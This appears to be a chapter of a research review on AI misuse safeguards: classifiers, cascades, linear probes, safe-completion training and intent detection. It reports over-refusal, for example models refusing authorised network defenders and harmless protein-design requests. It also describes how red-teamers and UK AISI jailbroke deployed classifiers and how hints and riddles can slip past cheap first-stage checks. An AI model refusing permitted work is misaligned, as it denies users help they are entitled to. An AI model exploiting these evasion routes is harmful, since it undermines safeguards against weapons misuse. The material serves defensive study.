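Cunningham and colleagues again paid testers to attack the systems, this time with eight questions about weapons. They counted a strategy as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers and 2 in about 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one of the 2 worked on all eight, and it took 100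 hours to find.

The two systems also differed in the size of the classifier that read the answers. In the older system, it was smaller than the one that read requests. In the new system, the larger model, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, read the answers too, which is also why compute use rose by half. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are harder to get past, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model, and the experiment can't show how much. The older work by Sun and colleagues on replies such as "I think so" gives independent reason to think that context helps, but it concerned insults, not attackers who adapt.

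A classifier that reads the question and the answer together has more context, but it may still need knowledge that neither contains. When a model answers "The second one" to the question about elves, goblins and dragons, the two together contain everything the classifier needs. If a user asks only who runs the wizards' bank and the model describes goblins without naming them, the classifier still has to know something about Harry Potter or recognise goblins from details such as their ears.

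### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues next split the work between two exchange classifiers. In this *cascade*, a small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage costs some computation but doesn't block the user, so the small classifier can afford to be oversensitive. The cost is

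cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each classifier on all traffic, and f is the share that the first passes on. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. That gives 0.43 times the cost of running the large classifier on everything, with the small classifier responsible for 77% of it.

The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from replacing the large classifier with an updated one, which cut its compute by a factor of 3. Everything else, including the cascade, accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

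Other developers use similar designs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's biology safeguards first use a fast classifier that checks only whether the subject is biology, then a second classifier that uses more computation to judge the content. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of safeguards for Google's models, examines a cascade with two thresholds. The share of exchanges that score between them determines how much extra computation the second stage needs.

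A cascade is particularly weak against hints. It blocks an exchange only if the first stage flags it, so a riddle that the small classifier scores as harmless never reaches the larger one, which might have solved it. Lowering the first threshold helps only if the small classifier scores the riddle as at least slightly suspicious. The tests of guards and guarded models showed that small models are generally the worst at riddles, so a small model is an awkward choice for the stage that screens every exchange.

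### Using what the guarded model has already computed

The final system replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the model normally uses and discards. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ contains the activations from every layer at token t, W and b are the weights and constant that the probe learns, and pₜ is its estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe needs very little computation because the guarded model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8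 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

On its own this simple probe makes too many errors, and two changes to its training improve it. The first is smoothing, which averages the scores of the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

The researchers averaged the probe's scores over M = 16 tokens. If one token scores 10 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is −1.25, so a single odd word doesn't set off the probe. In deployment they use a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

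The second change concerns which tokens count in training. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful exchange often begins innocently. Penalising the probe for rating that beginning as harmless would teach it to be suspicious of ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's penalty by how harmful the probe thinks the exchange looks at that point:

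wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, 1 / (1 + e^(−z̄ₜ)))

The sums cover the token positions in the exchange. The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1. In an exchange with only two positions, scoring −3 and 2, the first receives 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. If the exchange is harmful, the low score at the first position adds almost nothing to the penalty. If it is harmless, nearly all the penalty comes from the false alarm at the second position. This makes sense because one false alarm would have cut off the user's answer.

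Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not been used in training. It beat the cascade's small classifier and nearly matched the large one, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Using fewer layers or removing either change to the training made it worse.

The probe worked better still when combined with a separate classifier. The researchers chose the best mix of the two scores on the test data, which slightly favours the combination, but an equal mix did nearly as well. The probe's scores matched the classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other, so the probe and the classifier could each catch attacks that the other missed. Yang found something similar when pairing fixed rules with a language model judge.

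In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on a weighted score:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives 3 and the classifier −2, which correspond to probabilities of 95% and 12%. The combined score is 0.75, or 68%, and whether the system blocks the exchange depends on the threshold. Combining the scores lets a strong result from one check outweigh a weak result from the other, whereas simple votes, like those in the Gandalf experiment, would count strong and weak objections equally.

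### How strong is the evidence of improvement?

The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the separate classifiers, and the last column gives the share of ordinary traffic each system refused.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
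| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The extra computation has clearly fallen. Anthropic puts it at about 1% for Claude Opus 4 with the final system, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. Testers found 15 vulnerabilities in the first two systems combined, and 24.5% of the attempts on those systems targeted the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, each vulnerability would have had a 24.5% chance of being found in the exchange classifier. The probability of finding two or fewer there by chance is about 0.25, far above the conventional 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The same test gives a probability of about 0.15 when comparing the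 final system with the separate classifiers.

Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000, and lowers the probability to about 0.045. That favours reading the question and answer together, but pooling makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the three systems differ in other ways and nobody planned the pooled test in advance. The attempts also aren't independent, since one person may send thousands of messages while refining a single strategy.

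The guarded model also changed between tests. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters little, because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers sample questions with the scoring criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Those changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the new systems' results more impressive. But the researchers also cut the rewards for strategies that got fewer questions answered. A strategy that gets six answered still counts as a high-risk vulnerability, so testers had less reason to submit some of the strategies counted in the table.

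No tester in the paid programme found a strategy that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the cascade. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The outside experts' success against the cascade suggests that a more skilled group might find one.

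The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation, which is correct if the comparison is with the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues measured. But the separate classifiers in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues built themselves, refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that figure is just under a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any justified refusals, so the share of harmless requests refused may be lower.

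### Can a probe catch a hint?

A probe might be especially useful against implied meaning. A separate guard has to infer that meaning for itself, whereas a probe reads the activations of the model that is about to answer. If that model has inferred that the question about the wizards' bank is about goblins, the idea of goblins should be present somewhere in its activations, even if the word never appears. The probe would then interpret the question as well as the model does, because it would be using the model's own interpretation.

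This is an inference. Cunningham and colleagues don't test it or report separate results for riddles or metaphors. Two findings make it plausible. Cywiński and colleagues could often read a secret word from the middle layers of a model that was only hinting at it. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) found that probes did no better than chance on encoded text that a model couldn't decode, but could detect the harmful content once the model had learned to decode it. A probe that behaved this way would also avoid some needless blocking, since it wouldn't flag a hint that the guarded model was too weak to understand.

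There are also two reasons for doubt. First, Karne found that Gemma's internal signal of harm faded as the wording softened. A probe trained to detect a subject, such as a class of weapon, may hold up better than one trained to detect harm in general, because a model can still represent what a request is about after its signal of harm fades. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of probe on riddles. Second, the robot in Karne and Balaji's kitchen could carry out an instruction without inferring the harmful reason behind it, so a probe might have no decoded hint to find.

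Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because attackers can manipulate a model's words more easily than its internal activity. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's preliminary tests suggested probes may resist one kind of automated attack better than classifiers that read text.

A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, because its weights fit that model's activations, so each new model needs a new probe. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations and has to rely on classifiers that read the text.

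### Deployed versions in 2026

These systems have done worse in later tests than in the paid programme. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that automated testing had produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's deployed constitutional classifiers and the classifier that checks requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute's accounts were exempt from the bans that so many flagged requests would normally trigger. The paper recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone.

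Safeguards have nevertheless become harder to defeat. According to Computer Weekly, UK AISI found a way past every system it had tested, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and used classifiers to restrict those abilities. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that within days an outsider claimed to have jailbroken the model, which Anthropic denied. A separate report said that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In response, the US government imposed export controls on the model three days after its release. Anthropic then suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way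 to check users' nationality.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The company expects that someone eventually will find one. It maintains that the Amazon technique produced only routine defensive work that other models would also do.

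If that account is right, the case differs from a riddle because the request and the answer both dealt openly with software flaws, so nothing needed decoding. The difficulty was deciding whether work that helps both defenders and attackers should count as restricted, and reading the request and the answer together doesn't settle that.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the change also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company describes this as a deliberate *safety margin*. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the boundary still gets something harmless. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards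 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Biology shows how much over-blocking depends on the rules. When Fable 5 launched, its classifier blocked nearly all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that in August the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on newly generated data. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut the number of biology requests that triggered the classifier by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms and laboratory results now get through, but virology and toxicology remain blocked because they have both medical and military uses. The 0.05% refusal rate therefore applies only to one set of rules and thresholds, and a developer who uses the same design with different ones can block far more.

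Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes safeguards against hacking with the same structure as the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe screens all traffic, a separate classifier examines what the probe passes on, and the decision combines both results. In Fable 5.1, the probe passes on anything related to cybersecurity, so this stage is more like OpenAI's topic filter than a jailbreak detector. Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

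The classifiers no longer have to end the conversation when they flag something. On most of Anthropic's services, a flagged request to Fable 5.1 goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with weaker hacking abilities. A programmer whose harmless question sets off the classifiers still gets an answer, though from a less capable model.

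## Can a model be trained to limit its answer instead of judging the request?

When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, a weaker model usually answers it. OpenAI aims for a similar compromise with a single model by training it to help as far as the rules allow and leave out the restricted detail. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) call such an answer a *safe-completion* in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They developed the method at OpenAI for GPT-5, and every GPT-5 model uses it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

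The method is mainly for *dual-use requests*, which may serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. That person could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building a bomb. *OR-Bench* (2024), the test of over-refusal, had already called for finer distinctions between responses, on the grounds that "refusal is a false binary".

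### The same question in two wordings

OpenAI's earlier models, such as o3, learned through *refusal training*, which teaches a model to decide whether to answer a request fully or refuse it. Yuan and colleagues illustrate a weakness of this method with two questions about setting off fireworks from a distance. One reads like a technical exercise and the other like a plain request for instructions, but both ask for the same figures. o3 answered the exercise in full and refused the other question in one sentence.

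Neither version states a harmful purpose, though the researchers label the refused one malicious. o3 seems to have reacted to the phrasing, so it could have given the figures to a bomb-maker and refused a professional with a permit.

Other models have the same problem. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The researchers describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the requests came from real use, so the tasks may have differed too. They got clearer evidence by changing the wording of the same tasks. Some students had said they were authorised defenders, and when the researchers removed those remarks, the refusal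 rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

GPT-5 withheld the figures when asked the technical version of the fireworks question. It pointed the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers or a circuit calculation with the numbers left blank. A licensed operator could use that help, but it would be of little use to a bomb-maker. The paper doesn't show how GPT-5 answered the other version, so we can't tell from this example whether it treats the two alike.

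### Three kinds of answer

Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request, OpenAI's written policy for that kind of content (such as wrongdoing or privacy), and an instruction to consult the policy. If the request is harmless, the model answers directly. If the content is restricted but not completely forbidden, it gives a safe-completion, meaning general guidance without operational steps. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why, and suggests alternatives.

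Another model checks the results against the policy and discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original requests with the recorded reasoning and answers, but without the policy text. The new model must therefore learn the policy well enough to reason about it from memory. OpenAI had trained o3 in much the same way, but o3's training examples allowed only two choices, complying or refusing.

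The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and two graders score each one. The reward is

r = h × s

where s is safety and h is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. An answer that follows the policy gets s = 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a minor violation gets something in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by helping indirectly with a clear explanation and useful alternatives.

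The table uses invented scores for a request that would be dangerous to answer in full.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Partial answer within the policy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Partial answer with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

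Multiplying the scores matters because if OpenAI averaged them, the dangerous full answer would earn 0.50, almost as much as the bare refusal's 0.55. The formula also discourages needless refusals. Almost any answer to a harmless question gets s = 1, so the most helpful one earns the most and a refusal earns very little.

Yuan and colleagues aim for the model to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy, but the formula doesn't guarantee strict compliance. In the table, the answer with too much detail would beat the partial answer if its safety score were above about 0.78. A model could therefore learn to commit small violations to be more helpful, unless the safety grader penalizes them heavily.

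### From seeking harm to helping with it

OpenAI also had to change its policy on wrongdoing, because the old one was about requests. A model was supposed to refuse requests that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled ones that did. The new policy restricts answers that provide *meaningful facilitation*, meaning they would make a harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting help, sensitive data and new ideas can all count as facilitation.

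For example, if someone asks which strategies work best for car thieves, the model may describe well-known methods in broad terms but may not explain how to carry them out. OpenAI (2025) takes the same approach in its Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Under the Model Spec, some kinds of instruction "require refusal or safe completion".

### What the experiments found

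Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The controlled comparison used two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering. These models also differ in design, training data and general ability.

The researchers gave the models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four answers to each. An automatic grader judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy, and a grader rated how helpful the safe answers were from 1 to 4. GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

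In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also improved safety on dual-use prompts, but made little difference on malicious ones. The model trained this way did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Much of GPT-5's 10-point advantage on malicious prompts may therefore have come from its other differences from o3. The researchers suggest another explanation, that stronger models learn the method better.

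In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point. This is partly because of the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, advice about safety scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3. A model trained to add advice and alternatives to its refusals will score higher almost by definition.

The remaining mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The controlled pair shifted in the same direction, although its two models were about equally safe overall on these prompts. One would expect this from the training, because a refusal-trained model that misjudges a request tends to answer it fully, whereas a model trained to limit its answer may go only a little too far.

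People also preferred the new method's answers. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Models compared | Rated safe, refusal training | Rated safe, safe-completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

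The remaining helpfulness judgements were ties. Reviewers also rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe in the controlled pair, and half as many in the other. These ratings are a useful check on the automatic graders, but OpenAI ran the study and chose the prompts. The reviewers had a good record on office-type tasks but may not recognise a dangerous technical detail.

OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main, GPT-5's faster model, was significantly safer than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on illegal activity, and credits safe-completions for this. But the model was significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, though OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual content to be of low severity. One possible reason is that leaving out detail makes instructions less dangerous but does little to make a threat less harmful. Still, in the controlled comparison, safe-completion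 training improved results on malicious prompts about hate, so the method may not be the cause.

None of these experiments reports separate results for riddles, idioms or indirect references.

### How much the request still matters

The request still affects the answer in the method OpenAI calls "output-centric". If a user says they want to blow up a building, the policy requires the model to refuse, even if it could give the same general information to anyone else. The model also has to judge the request when it decides whether to answer directly. Both graders read the request as well as the answer when they set the reward.

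Like an exchange classifier, the graders need the request because a reply such as "The second one" can't be judged alone. Safe-completion training is therefore closer to building an exchange classifier's judgement into the model than to filtering its output. It differs from refusal training mainly in that the model learns to base its response on whether the answer would help someone do harm, rather than on whether the user seems to want to do harm.

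If a model refuses people who state a harmful purpose, they get less help than people who keep quiet about it. That doesn't make the quiet user much more dangerous, provided the model withholds the important details from both. Under refusal training, a user who hides the purpose could get a full answer, including those details.

### Should it work better against hints?

In principle, a model can be trained to limit its answer instead of judging the request. Suppose a puzzle game lets a model talk freely about goblins but not explain how to get past the goblin at the gate. A player asks how a traveller might win over "the short fellow with the long fingers". A model trained to refuse forbidden requests has to recognise this as one. A model trained to limit its answer can also catch the problem while planning its answer, because the forbidden steps would appear in the plan however the player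 described the goblin. This also avoids relying on a weak guard that may not understand the hint, because the same model interprets the hint and limits the answer.

This works only if the model recognises that its answer would be harmful. Karne's experiments suggest that it may not always do so, since Gemma answered many indirectly worded requests in harmful detail while its internal signal of harm faded. Safe-completion training might strengthen that recognition, but nobody seems to have tested this with riddles. Such training also can't help much when the answer looks ordinary and only the purpose is harmful, as with the robot that put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick.

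Partial answers are a poor way to protect a secret. If the password is "goblin", a model that withholds the word but reveals that it is a creature from folklore has followed the spirit of safe-completion and nearly given the password away. In the Gandalf experiment, asking for partial information was one of the most successful strategies. Safe-completion suits harms that grow with the amount of detail, but even a vague hint may be enough to reveal a password. Because the reward scores one answer at a time, it also does little to train the model to detect when several harmless answers add up to a harmful one.

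### General answers are not always safe

The closest evidence on wording comes from *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on 115 dual-use requests, each written in five versions with the same meaning. On average, the models answered all five versions safely for 53% of the requests and all five unsafely for 21%. For the other 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording.

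Most of these models came from other companies, so the average doesn't measure OpenAI's method. The result for GPT-5.4, one of GPT-5's successors, is more relevant. Uppaal and colleagues scored usefulness from 0 to 1 and gave every unsafe answer a zero. GPT-5.4 had the best average score on dual-use requests, but its best and worst scores across the five wordings of a request differed by 0.27 on average. When the researchers counted only safe answers, the difference was 0.08. Most of the variation therefore came from changes in wording that affected whether the answer was safe. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's training had reduced this problem, because there was no refusal-trained version of GPT-5.4 for comparison.

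The researchers then took the requests that each model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could recognise the limit even though it had given unsafe detail when answering. Some other models more often chose an unrestricted answer, which suggests that they hadn't recognised the risk at all.

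General answers were also less safe than OpenAI's description of the method suggests. The table shows how the 20 models responded to dual-use requests. Outright refusals were very rare, so the researchers left them out.

| Response | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | Just over half | 19% |
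| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without steps can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. Models also did worse on requests for explanation or troubleshooting than on requests for a plan, where the danger is easier to see.

The table doesn't show that making an answer more general makes it more dangerous. The models chose how to respond, and they may have given direct answers mostly to milder requests. The automatic grader was also least reliable on dual-use requests. On a scale from 0 to 3, its harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78, while one person's ratings differed from the others' by an average of 0.56.

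Still, 58% is too high for vagueness to be a good test of safety. The gap between 58% and 19% suggests that changing the task works better than answering the original one vaguely. GPT-5 changed the task in its reply about fireworks by offering a list of questions for suppliers. In the puzzle game, a vague account of the goblin's weaknesses might let the player work out the rest, but an offer to help design a new goblin would reveal nothing about the original.

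### What counts as a refusal?

A model that gives partial answers is hard to compare with one that refuses. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested models on requests to help with protein design. Nine of 18 models hedged but partly helped with requests involving the most dangerous organisms and toxins, a pattern that a simple refusal rate doesn't show. A hedged answer may be a good safe-completion or a dangerous answer with a warning attached, and the only way to tell is to read it.

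The same study found that GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of requests about harmless human proteins, slightly more than the 51.9% of intermediate-risk requests it refused. That is a poor result for a line of models OpenAI had trained to avoid needless refusals. But the study tested whole services, including any separate filters, so the refusals may not have come from the model's training.

Researchers also define refusal differently. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health support, defines it as any failure to engage with a request in the way the context leads the user to expect, which includes safe-completions that redirect the conversation. Someone in distress who receives a list of resources instead of a reply to what they wrote may well feel refused.

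Ren and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a safe-completion must also warn the user about harmful text in a picture. The best of 18 models, the small GPT-5 Nano, met this standard only 12.9% of the time, and the GPT-5 family averaged 7.9%. We can infer little from these results about whether OpenAI's training achieved its aim, because OpenAI's policy lets a model answer a harmless request without adding a warning.

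OpenAI's "safe completion rate" has become less demanding than its name suggests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses it as the main safety score and defines it as the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions don't break the rules, so a bare refusal would pass. OpenAI measures needless refusals separately and reports that Astra improved on both, but the safe completion rate alone can't show whether a model gives useful partial answers.

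### Later versions of the idea

Other researchers have tried to get similar answers without retraining the model. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, steer a model's internal activity as it writes. They find one direction in that activity associated with refusing and another associated with explaining a refusal and offering an alternative. The strength of each push changes with the position i in the answer, whose maximum length is T:

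refusal push = a × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative push = b × (1 + √(i/T))

Here a and b are the starting strengths. When the answer reaches a quarter of the maximum length, the push toward refusal has fallen by half and the push toward a safe alternative has grown by half, so the answer begins as a refusal and turns into constructive advice. On two small open models, this method produced more safe alternatives in response to harmful requests and largely preserved performance on harmless tasks.

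However, steering begins only if the model's internal activity already points towards refusal when it reads the request. A riddle that doesn't trigger this activity gets an ordinary answer. Kwon and colleagues have improved what a model does after it decides to refuse, but it still bases that decision on the request, which is the part of refusal training that OpenAI set out to replace.

OpenAI has extended its approach by giving the model more context. It tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence that reveal a harmful purpose only when read as a whole. It also tests the model with a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. When Astra acts as an agent, the graders judge its actions as well as its final reply, which matters because a harmless reply can follow a harmful action.

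OpenAI has also trained Astra to be stricter with users flagged as potentially high risk, across a wider range of dual-use requests. One user can therefore get a fuller answer than another to the same question, even if the answer would reveal the same thing to both.

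## Can a system act on why someone asks, or on who is asking?

Suppose a goblin in a puzzle game opens his gate to anyone who solves a riddle, and the same riddle is also a crossword clue. The game's makers don't mind if a model helps with crosswords, but they don't want it to help players cheat. A crossword solver and a cheat can type the same words and want the same answer, so checking the request, the answer or both together can't distinguish them. The model could help one and refuse the other only under *intent-based enforcement*, which depends on the asker's likely purpose.

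The text of a request doesn't establish its purpose. The cheat can easily add "it's for a crossword", and the model can't check. The same problem arises in serious cases. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Someone planning a weapon might ask for similar steps, and Anthropic says sophisticated actors know how to pass such work off as ordinary research.

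A stated purpose is more informative when it counts against the speaker. A player who admits to cheating has little reason to lie, while a player who mentions a crossword gains from the claim whether or not it is true, so it makes sense to take a stated bad purpose seriously and discount a stated good one. The models Campbell and colleagues studied went further than discounting, and refused students more often when the students said they were authorised defenders.

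### One task, three purposes

It is easier to test whether models respond to a purpose that the text does reveal. OpenSafeIntent, the test by Uppaal and colleagues, also does this. Alongside each dual-use request, it includes plainly harmless and plainly malicious versions of the same task, keeping the subject, the kind of help and the level of detail the same. If a test draws its harmful and harmless requests from different tasks, a model can do well by reacting only to the topic.

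GPT-5.4 wrote the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. GPT-5.4 often made the dual-use version too harmful or too innocent and had to rewrite it, which suggests that the range of ambiguous requests is narrow. Four students then reviewed the sets and agreed with nearly all the labels.

One of the measures, *triplet safety*, is the share of sets in which a model answered all three versions safely. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B were about equally safe on average, but GPT-5.4 answered all three versions safely more often. Models were most consistent on harassment and physical violence, and least consistent on dangerous substances and private data.

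The table shows some of the usefulness scores, in which an unsafe answer counts as zero. For the last column, the researchers took the lower of the harmless and dual-use scores in each set and averaged those.

| Model | All three versions | Dual-use version | Lower of harmless and dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
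| gpt-oss-20b | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Average of 20 models | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The gap between the last two columns shows how far a model gave better help to the ambiguous asker than to the plainly innocent one, which is backwards. The first three models almost never made this error, while the last three made it more often.

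Models were also almost as helpful when the purpose was unclear. When a model answered both the harmless and the dual-use version safely, its usefulness score fell by only 0.04 on average. Most of the points models lost on dual-use requests were for unsafe answers rather than cautious ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own. When it made errors on dual-use requests, it usually rated answers as less harmful than people did, so the models may have given more unsafe answers than the scores indicate.

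A model can also score perfectly on triplet safety without noticing the purpose, by giving the same limited answer to all three versions. A model that did adjust its help perfectly would still give full help to anyone who sent the harmless version. The malicious users a developer fears most have good reason to hide their purpose, and because the task is the same in all three versions, they can switch to the harmless wording after reading a few refusals. OpenSafeIntent therefore measures how models treat people who reveal their purpose.

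### Can models detect a hidden purpose?

There is less evidence on concealed purposes, and it is less encouraging. In Karne and Balaji's kitchen scenario, guards rarely caught a harmful reason that was only implied. *LSR* (2026), a small test in four West African languages, found that models frequently refused harmful requests in English but not requests with the same purpose in those languages. Both results suggest that models often react to familiar wording rather than to what the user is trying to do.

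*Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models answer unsafely because they fail to recover the purpose of a request or despite recovering it. It words each of 120 high-risk purposes in four ways, with and without concrete context and with and without an explicit sign of the risk. It then scores whether a model can recover the purpose and whether its response is safe. Uppaal and colleagues found both kinds of failure, which need different training to fix.

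When a model works as an agent, a system that judges a request's purpose also has to consider the agent's job. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 887 requests to 35 agents as benign, out-of-scope, abusive or malicious. A request for a poem is presumably out of scope for an agent that handles refunds, but it isn't malicious. A system that treats every unexpected request as an attack would mistake confused customers for attackers.

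More text from the same person can help a system judge why they are asking. GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests where only the whole conversation reveals a harmful purpose. Extra context doesn't help with the riddle at the goblin's gate, because a cheat can send it as the first and only message.

### The arithmetic of rare bad intentions

Even an excellent detector of bad intentions would mostly flag innocent people, because bad intentions are rare. Suppose 1 asker in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everybody else. If b is the malicious share of all askers, c the share of malicious askers that the detector catches and a its false alarm rate, then

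P(malicious, given a flag) = cb / (cb + a(1 − b))

which comes to 0.0098, or just under 1%. About 99 of every 100 people flagged are innocent. The table gives the numbers for a million askers.

| Group | Malicious | Innocent | Innocent people per malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 101 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,901 |

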